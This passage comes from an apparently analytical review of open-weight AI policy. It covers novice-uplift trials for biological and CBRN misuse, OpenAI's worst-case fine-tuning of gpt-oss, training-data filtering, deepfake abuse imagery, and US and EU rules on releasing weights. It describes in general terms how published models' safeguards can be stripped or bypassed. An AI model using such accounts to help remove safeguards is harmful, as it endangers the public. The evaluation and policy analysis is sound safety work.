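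The largest trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using one not known to cause disease. The developers' safety filters were off, which brings the trial closer to the conditions of open weights.

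Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group came to see the models as less useful during the trial.

The AI group did better in some other respects. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make success less likely or more than twice as likely.

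So few participants completed the core tasks that the main result is not very informative. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses only "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether AI helps someone obtain them.

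Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran a much bigger planning exercise, mostly at Amazon. They had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unreleased model. They counted uplift as "material" only if the model significantly raised at least one score by a tenth of its scale or more, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for the other three.

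A model can fall short of this demanding standard and still give some help. In chemistry, for example, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but not the science. Even so, the study is the best evidence against assuming that a model with expert knowledge makes its users experts. Reviewers judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the biological plans, yet the 139 participants in that part of the study showed no material uplift.

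| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Planned a biological attack | 0.22 points lower out of 9; not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Answered written questions about creating a threat | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Solved biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate |
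| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Worked in a laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI; not significant |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 non-experts | Planned a biological attack | No material uplift |

Averaging these results would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer exercises and laboratory work. A person may need the skills measured by all three, and improving one does not help much if another is missing.

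The 2024 conclusion therefore holds only in part. There is still no good evidence that AI gives novices a large advantage in the laboratory, but it is no longer reasonable to say that AI offers them little more than a web search. Zhang and colleagues also mention that Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards.

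These trials are also dated. Participants in Hong's laboratory trial mostly used closed models from mid-2025. In July 2026, CAISI judged that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now probably download a model at least as helpful as the ones in Hong's trial. None of the five trials tested experienced biologists in a laboratory, although such biologists may be closer than novices to being able to do serious harm.

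The laboratory results strengthen the argument for stopping harm where it happens, such as by screening DNA orders and controlling materials. If practical work remains the main obstacle, these measures should help whether the attacker's model is open or closed. The computer-based results weaken the marginal-risk argument where it assumes that web search is an adequate substitute for AI.

### Testing open-weight models before release

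In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models and published an unusually direct test of open-weight risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse, then measured how capable it became. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of test two years earlier.

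Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The first of OpenAI's two comparisons, with o3, is useful because it ties the decision to a fixed level of risk and so avoids the rising baseline in NTIA's test. The main weakness is that OpenAI tested its own model, chose the threshold and decided whether to release the model. A malicious group with different data or more time might also draw more harmful capability from the model than OpenAI did.

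The result could be reassuring only briefly, because OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level for biology, as Fortune (2025) had reported in June. OpenAI applied that rating to ChatGPT Agent in July, before it published gpt-oss. According to *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the rating means OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI has also rejected waiting for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. That reasoning applies even more strongly to published weights, because OpenAI cannot take them back.

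A more recent example shows how differently developers can apply the idea of marginal risk. The American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3.

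Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because everyone used an AI model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. At most, it is weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3.

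Reflection nevertheless needed that comparison for its own safety framework. It rated Beam's risk as "Limited", which means that the model does not materially add to the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The baseline for this rating therefore rises as more capable open-weight models are released.

Existing open-weight models appear to have strong practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens. Reflection tested 13 of them, including Beam, on this knowledge, and all scored between 48% and 61%, with Beam narrowly first. A score of 31% is better than the median expert managed on questions in their own field. The models' safeguards varied much more. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65% and two other models refused 61% and 77%. The remaining ten refused 36% or less, so many users would not need to remove the safeguards.

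The two cases support the marginal-risk argument as a method, since a developer can measure added risk before publishing anything. But they also support those who want a fixed limit because release can't be undone.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training is meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it contains. Another approach is to keep that knowledge out of the model, so that removing the refusals reveals much less.

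For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats, but about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which usually failed after a few dozen training steps.

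The filtering result is probably the most encouraging technical finding for people who want to publish weights safely, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let the model search for it. The models were also very small by 2026 standards. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which nobody can filter out without making the model useless to biologists.

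Filtering is also less suited to preventing hacking, because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. Moonshot still cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, so at least one leading developer thinks the approach is worth trying there.

Other developers have been slower to filter training data for specific risks. Reflection filtered personal information and sexual material out of Beam's training data, but described filtering aimed at individual harms as future work. The lack of that filtering may be one reason Beam did so well on the pathogen test, although most of its competitors did almost as well.

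Filtering weakens the second premise of the irreversibility argument, that anyone who holds the weights can undo the protections, because it may make undoing them expensive enough to deter most people. It doesn't affect the third premise, because a developer that finds a gap in its filter after publication still can't recall the model.

### Abusive images

Researchers can count synthetic sexual images and the tools people use to make them, so they don't have to estimate the risk from trials.

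In *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts checked about 11,000 of them and found 2,562 that were criminal and realistic enough for UK law to treat them like real photographs. Offenders could download everything they needed and make as many images as they wanted offline, where nobody could detect them. The charity also found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, though these figures do not separate open models from closed ones.

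Adults are also victims of deepfakes made with open image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 fine-tuned image models on two popular hosting sites that were designed to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, some of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the models' descriptions suggested that they were intended for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

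The original image generators were trained with far less computation than governments' thresholds specify. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lists 150,000 hours of computation on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly one-sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and one six-hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. NTIA recognised part of the problem in its 2024 report, warning in the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that a model's size may not correspond to its performance, especially for models that generate images or video.

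Lowering the thresholds would be a poor solution because it would cover thousands of harmless models. The thresholds were designed for dangers that grow with general capability, such as help with weapons, but making fake sexual images requires only a modest model and some photographs of the victim.

Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety either. In January 2026, users of Grok, a closed chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. After the scandal broke, xAI was able to restrict the feature because the model was closed. By contrast, when Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022, people who wanted to make such images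 could keep using the earlier version.

This evidence is the strongest real-world support for the irreversibility argument. It also fits the marginal-risk argument, because Kapoor and colleagues correctly identified the added risk using their framework. It weakens the case for relying only on defences at the point of harm, which cannot reach what people make and share privately.

### The International AI Safety Report

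The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarised the evidence available at the start of that year, without recommending for or against open weights. It found that open-weight models bring large benefits for research and business, especially to people and countries with few resources. It largely agreed with NTIA about the risks: safeguards can be removed, released models cannot be recalled, and their use is unmonitored.

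The report expressed more concern about biological weapons than the 2024 studies had. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This was a precaution, since the companies had not shown that their models would enable an attack. The safeguards depend partly on filters and monitoring, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Amazon responded to the radiological uplift it had found by giving its model further safety training and updating its content moderation system. The model then passed a retest.

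The report also highlighted specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, which attract much less public debate than chatbots. One assessment it cited found that 23% of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools come from universities and are useful for medicine, so restricting them would mean losing some of that benefit. They also require more expertise than a chatbot, which limits who can misuse them.

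These findings support the irreversibility argument for the most capable models and tools. The benefits to people with few resources support the argument about power, but none of the trials was designed to test it. A laboratory experiment on whether AI helps novices grow cells can't measure what a university in a poor country loses if it has to ask an American company for access.

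## US policy after the report: export controls on closed weights, then support for open ones

In July 2024, NTIA advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for now. The next month, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers partly responsible for modified copies of their models.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. A later amendment limited it to models that had also cost at least $100 million to train. No open-weight model of the time had used that much compute, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

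Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Open-weight developers objected to two parts of the bill in particular.

Under California's AI safety bill, a developer remained responsible for modified copies of its model, which the bill called derivatives, including those that other people had fine-tuned. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which mostly defends the bill, concedes that the May 16 version had a real flaw, because someone could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking on the liability for it.

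The other was the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which they cannot do to copies on other people's computers. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. Brookings lists the scope of this "kill switch" among the points opponents misrepresented. But the early wording can't have been very clear, because Wiener promised to amend it on both points.

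The California Legislature's final bill applied the duties to shut models down and report incidents only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computation to fine-tune a covered model had no obligations. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations before the resulting model stopped counting as a derivative. Above both limits, responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning.

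*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that no agency could lower the $10 million limit. For people who downloaded a model, only their own spending counted toward the limit, since they might not know how much the model had already been fine-tuned.

These changes fully resolved the complaint about shutdown but only part of the complaint about derivatives. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the modifications that worry people most. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter that the bill applied "liability to downstream use" (quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*). Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* pointed out that broad liability waivers had been a key part of open-source software's success.

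Jeremy Howard of the AI laboratory Answer.AI proposed a different solution in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He wanted the law to regulate the deployment of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, rather than the release of the models they are built on, such as GPT-4o. This would have removed the burden on open-weight developers, but also the bill's main protection against irreversible mistakes, because an attacker who runs downloaded weights in private is unlikely to comply with rules on deployment.

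The liability was narrower than many critics implied. It applied only to very large harms, and only if the developer had caused or materially enabled them. A developer that tested its model after cheap fine-tuning, as Seger and colleagues recommended, and found no serious danger would have had a good defence. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was probably the closest any American legislature had come to restricting the publication of weights.

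Bustamante records that the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that targeting the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. These reasons had little to do with open weights. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

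### An export control on closed weights

On January 15, 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework mainly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also restricted exports of model weights. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls these the first export controls on AI models.

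The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations to any other country, even if only to copy them to a foreign data centre. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was based outside the US and 18 partner countries, which included Japan, Germany and the UK. As an exception, companies based in those 19 countries could hold the weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

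In return, they had to protect the weights under the security rules that appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, so that a thief could not copy out the whole file unnoticed. The licence requirement also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

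The bureau gave several reasons for controlling weights in particular. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, and rivals can often copy or reverse-engineer its other parts. Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards, and a single theft could give a terrorist group "permanent access" to everything the model can do. The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

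The rule placed no new restrictions on API access, so a company in a country where officials would refuse to license the weights could still pay to use the model. Shevlane had earlier distinguished between using a model and possessing it, and the US government was now applying that distinction to foreign customers.

### The exemption for published weights

The control did not apply to published weights. Export law generally excludes published technology, but the bureau also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. For example, open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the best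 translation applications. The bureau cited NTIA's report and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

The control also did not cover private models fine-tuned from published weights, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

The most unusual provision tied the control on closed models to the progress of open ones. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open model on a set of common benchmarks. If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence, even if they were above the original threshold. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

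This wrote the third condition of NTIA's marginal-risk test into law, with the same rising baseline. It did not matter who published the open model, so a Chinese developer could have loosened American controls on American models by releasing a good enough open model of its own.

The table shows how the rule would have treated an American developer with a model above the threshold.

| What the developer does | What the rule required |
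|---|---|
| Publishes the weights, so that anyone in China can download them | No licence |
| Keeps the weights at home and sells API access to a Brazilian company | No new restriction |
| Copies the weights to its own data centre in Brazil | No licence if the site meets the security rules |
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian company | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| Sends the weights to a Chinese company | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |

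The export controls covered only unpublished weights, so a developer needed a licence to send a model's weights to a company in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. The security rules also ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication". Yet the bureau's reasons for fearing theft apply at least as strongly to publication, since terrorists can download a published model without stealing it.

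There were reasonable arguments for exempting open-weight models in January 2025. Publishing a model benefits researchers and small companies, whereas theft mainly benefits the thief. No existing open-weight model was above the threshold, and a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model was unlikely to give it away just to avoid export controls. The exemption's main weakness was that it had no upper limit. It would have applied equally to a small translation model and to the first open-weight model trained with 10^27 operations, and the bureau didn't specify what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

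### DeepSeek and the end of the export rule

Five days after the bureau published its rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a closed model, on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors reconsidered how many chips AI would need. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry.

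R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold in the export rule. A model could therefore come close to the best closed models with far less computation than the threshold.

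DeepSeek's efficiency also exposed a flaw in the provision that tied the control to open models. The bureau wanted to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best open one, but the rule compared the number of operations used to train them. If an efficient developer published an open model trained with little computation, a less capable closed model could have remained subject to the control because it had taken more computation to train.

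The political effect was larger. The main geopolitical worry about open weights had been that American developers were helping China, but now a Chinese company was giving Americans a leading model. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 to their cloud customers within about ten days. Keeping American weights closed no longer looked like a reliable way to preserve a lead, and it risked leaving the world's developers to build on Chinese models.

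DeepSeek's success weakened the case for controlling the publication of American weights more than the case for controlling chips, because DeepSeek didn't need anyone's permission to publish its own weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Supporters of chip controls could reasonably conclude that the controls had held DeepSeek back.

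Some members of Congress wanted to restrict DeepSeek itself. One bill would have banned its app from government devices. A broader one, from Senator Josh Hawley, would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology, which might have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's weights. Congress did not pass Hawley's bill, but its defence act for 2026 required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

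These proposals often conflated the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of running its weights. The app sends users' data to servers in China, but running the weights on an American server sends DeepSeek nothing. Downloaded weights can still have weak safeguards or reflect Chinese censorship, but testers can check for both, as CAISI has since done with several Chinese models.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Both complaints were mainly about chips, and there was little separate debate about dropping the control on weights. The law firm ArentFox Schiff had not expected the new administration to reverse AI export controls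 anytime soon. No developer had to apply for a licence under the control on weights, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to another company, and that academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also makes the geopolitical argument that open models could become global standards, so the US should have leading ones "founded on American values".

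The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". It recommends making it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, expanding a national programme that gives researchers access to computing, models and data, and having NTIA encourage small businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had rejected actively promoting open models and chosen to monitor them instead.

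The administration still supported monitoring. Its plan asks CAISI to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks and, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. To reduce biological risk, the plan would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, which fits the argument for stopping harm where it happens.

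But the plan doesn't connect the testing to any decision about weights. It sets no threshold at which the government would stop encouraging publication, and its section on open models doesn't discuss the risk that people will remove safeguards or the fact that developers can't recall a model after publishing it. NTIA at least assumed that the government might have to change its mind. The plan gives good practical reasons for supporting most open models, but those reasons don't help much with the few that might be too dangerous to publish.

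### State laws and the White House accord

With no federal restriction on publication, the states have set most of the binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Wiener introduced a new, milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

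SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it avoids the provisions that made SB 1047 controversial among open-weight developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, not to keep that ability. The law also does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, but this wording leaves them free to publish weights.

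In practice, the law still affects open and closed developers differently, because a developer that has published its weights can report only the incidents it hears about. This makes compliance easier for that developer, but the state learns less about the models that are hardest to control.

SB 53 also handles marginal risk better than the federal export rule did. Its definition of catastrophic risk, set out in a later analysis by the California State Assembly, excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that its model adds no risk, but it can't cite another open-weight model, so the baseline doesn't rise each time someone publishes a more dangerous one.

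New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on large developers and take effect at the start of 2027. A revenue threshold exempts universities and small companies that publish weights, however capable their models are.

Rules about AI-generated content can be harder for open-weight developers to follow than these safety laws. SB 1000, a California bill, would require providers to embed in AI-generated content a label that is permanent or extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* points out that anyone with the weights can remove the labelling step in an afternoon. So either the feasibility clause exempts open-weight models almost entirely, or their developers can't comply.

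The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), can't repeal a state law by itself.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's voluntary agreement with the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

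Audits and board oversight could make a company think harder before it publishes a model, but a company with both could still release the weights. The accord also has no Chinese signatories, although Chinese developers publish the most capable open-weight models.

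## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on August 1, 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some duties unless their models are among the most capable. The Act also covers American and Chinese developers who offer their models in the EU.

### How the exemption came about

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models and no exemption for open-source ones.

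The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on December 6, 2022, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The position added a category for general-purpose AI systems that explicitly included open-source software. Developers of systems that could serve a high-risk purpose would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. They could usually avoid this by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions. That would have been a weak safeguard for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how they are used.

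The European Parliament went further on June 14, 2023, when it voted by 499 to 28 to regulate "foundation models" directly. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database, even if they released it under an open-source licence. Parliament's exemption for open-source AI components did not cover foundation models.

Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* criticised the draft for praising open-source components in its introductory recitals while leaving models out of the exemption in the binding text. It also objected that Parliament would treat a powerful new base model and a small fine-tuned improvement the same. Stability AI had an obvious interest because it published open-weight image generators, but the second objection was fair, because a volunteer who improved someone else's model could have faced the same duties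 as the company that built it.

The negotiators then moved toward two tiers of rules, with stricter ones for the most capable models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the models, and proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in more detail a few months later.

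Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that April, was the best-known European developer of open-weight models and lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, as other EU safety laws do, rather than the models inside them. France was defending almost the same position, but that doesn't prove Mistral determined French policy, since France and Germany had their own reasons to protect young national AI companies.

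The negotiators reached a deal late on December 8, 2023. Parliament got binding rules for models, but most models face only duties on documentation and copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Open-source models outside this category got a partial exemption. The three governments also got their codes, but only as a way of complying with the law.

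Mistral published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B the same day. The model uses about 13 billion weights for each token, so Mistral would have had to train it on roughly 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, several times more than the largest developers were using. The deal therefore imposed few requirements on Mistral's open models. In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, the company launched Mistral Large, a more capable model with closed weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's open alternative to the large American companies.

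### What an open licence removes

The Act distinguishes between AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and the models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or are subject to its transparency rules, for example because they interact directly with people. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption surprisingly limited. Most of the Act's duties concern the systems that the exemption does not cover.

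Two other provisions matter more for open weights. Article 53(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts developers of open-source models from two documentation duties. Article 54(6) exempts such developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists another exemption, in Article 25(4), for suppliers of open-source tools, but warns that all the exemptions have limits.

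| Duty | Closed model, or open-weight model with a restrictive licence | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
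| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers explained the exemption in Recital 102, writing that open-source models can contribute to research and economic growth, and that they already provide a high level of transparency if developers publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

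The second reason is only partly convincing. Published weights let outsiders test a model, but they don't reveal how the developer trained it or what its own tests found. The technical documentation must cover both, but the exemption removes the duty to prepare it. A developer could therefore find a dangerous ability in a model below the systemic-risk threshold, publish the weights under the MIT licence, and have no duty to record the finding for the authorities.

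Lawmakers did accept this reasoning for copyright. *Recital 104* of the Act explains that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so developers must still meet their duties on both. Copyright holders therefore have a clearer right to information about an ordinary open-source model than safety researchers do.

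### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Openness may make such a model easier to study, but not less useful to someone planning an attack. Recital 110 lists the release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that influence these risks.

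A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training starts. Recital 112 states that early notice is especially important for models the developer plans to release as open source, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release. The Act addresses the irreversibility of open release more directly than Biden's order, which required developers to report planned training but not plans to publish the model.

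The Act doesn't require permission to publish, however. A developer that has notified the Commission and met its duties can release the weights without waiting for an official decision.

A developer can try to show that its model does not belong in the category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Ruling out safeguards makes sense for open-weight models, because other people can remove them.

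Under the guidelines, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk because it is well behind the leaders. The Act reserves that category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level of capability. The level rises as models improve, like the baseline in NTIA's marginal-risk test, so a model could leave the category only because others have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before. The Commission can soften this effect by designating individual models as posing systemic risk.

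### The licence test

Under the guidelines, an open-source release must leave anyone free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and enough information about the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and use for others to work with it.

Developers may still verify the identity of users who download a model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence can require credit for the original developer and can require users to share modified versions on the same terms. Four kinds of restriction disqualify it:

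- permission only for research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model;
- extra conditions for users above a certain size;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The first restriction excludes Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model that Mistral released in July 2024 under a licence for research and other non-commercial use. GLM-5.3 is a harder case, because its licence requires a security review only from companies above a revenue limit. The guidelines allow safety terms that are proportionate to a serious risk and use objective, non-discriminatory criteria. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's use of the model would be, so the clause would probably fail. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash uses the MIT licence, which meets the test.

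The exemption's "no payment" condition is broad. A developer loses the exemption if it charges businesses while letting academics use the model for free, requires users to buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts as payment too. But a developer can publish the weights for free and sell optional services, which is how several Chinese and European companies make money.

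The open-source test also discourages one way of avoiding the Act. A developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU market, and a European company that then builds the model into a product there becomes responsible for the model. Meta's September 2024 licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Such a licence can't qualify as open-source under the guidelines. It could also leave the European company with duties that are hard to fulfil, because the company doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

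### Llama 3.1 above and below the line

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

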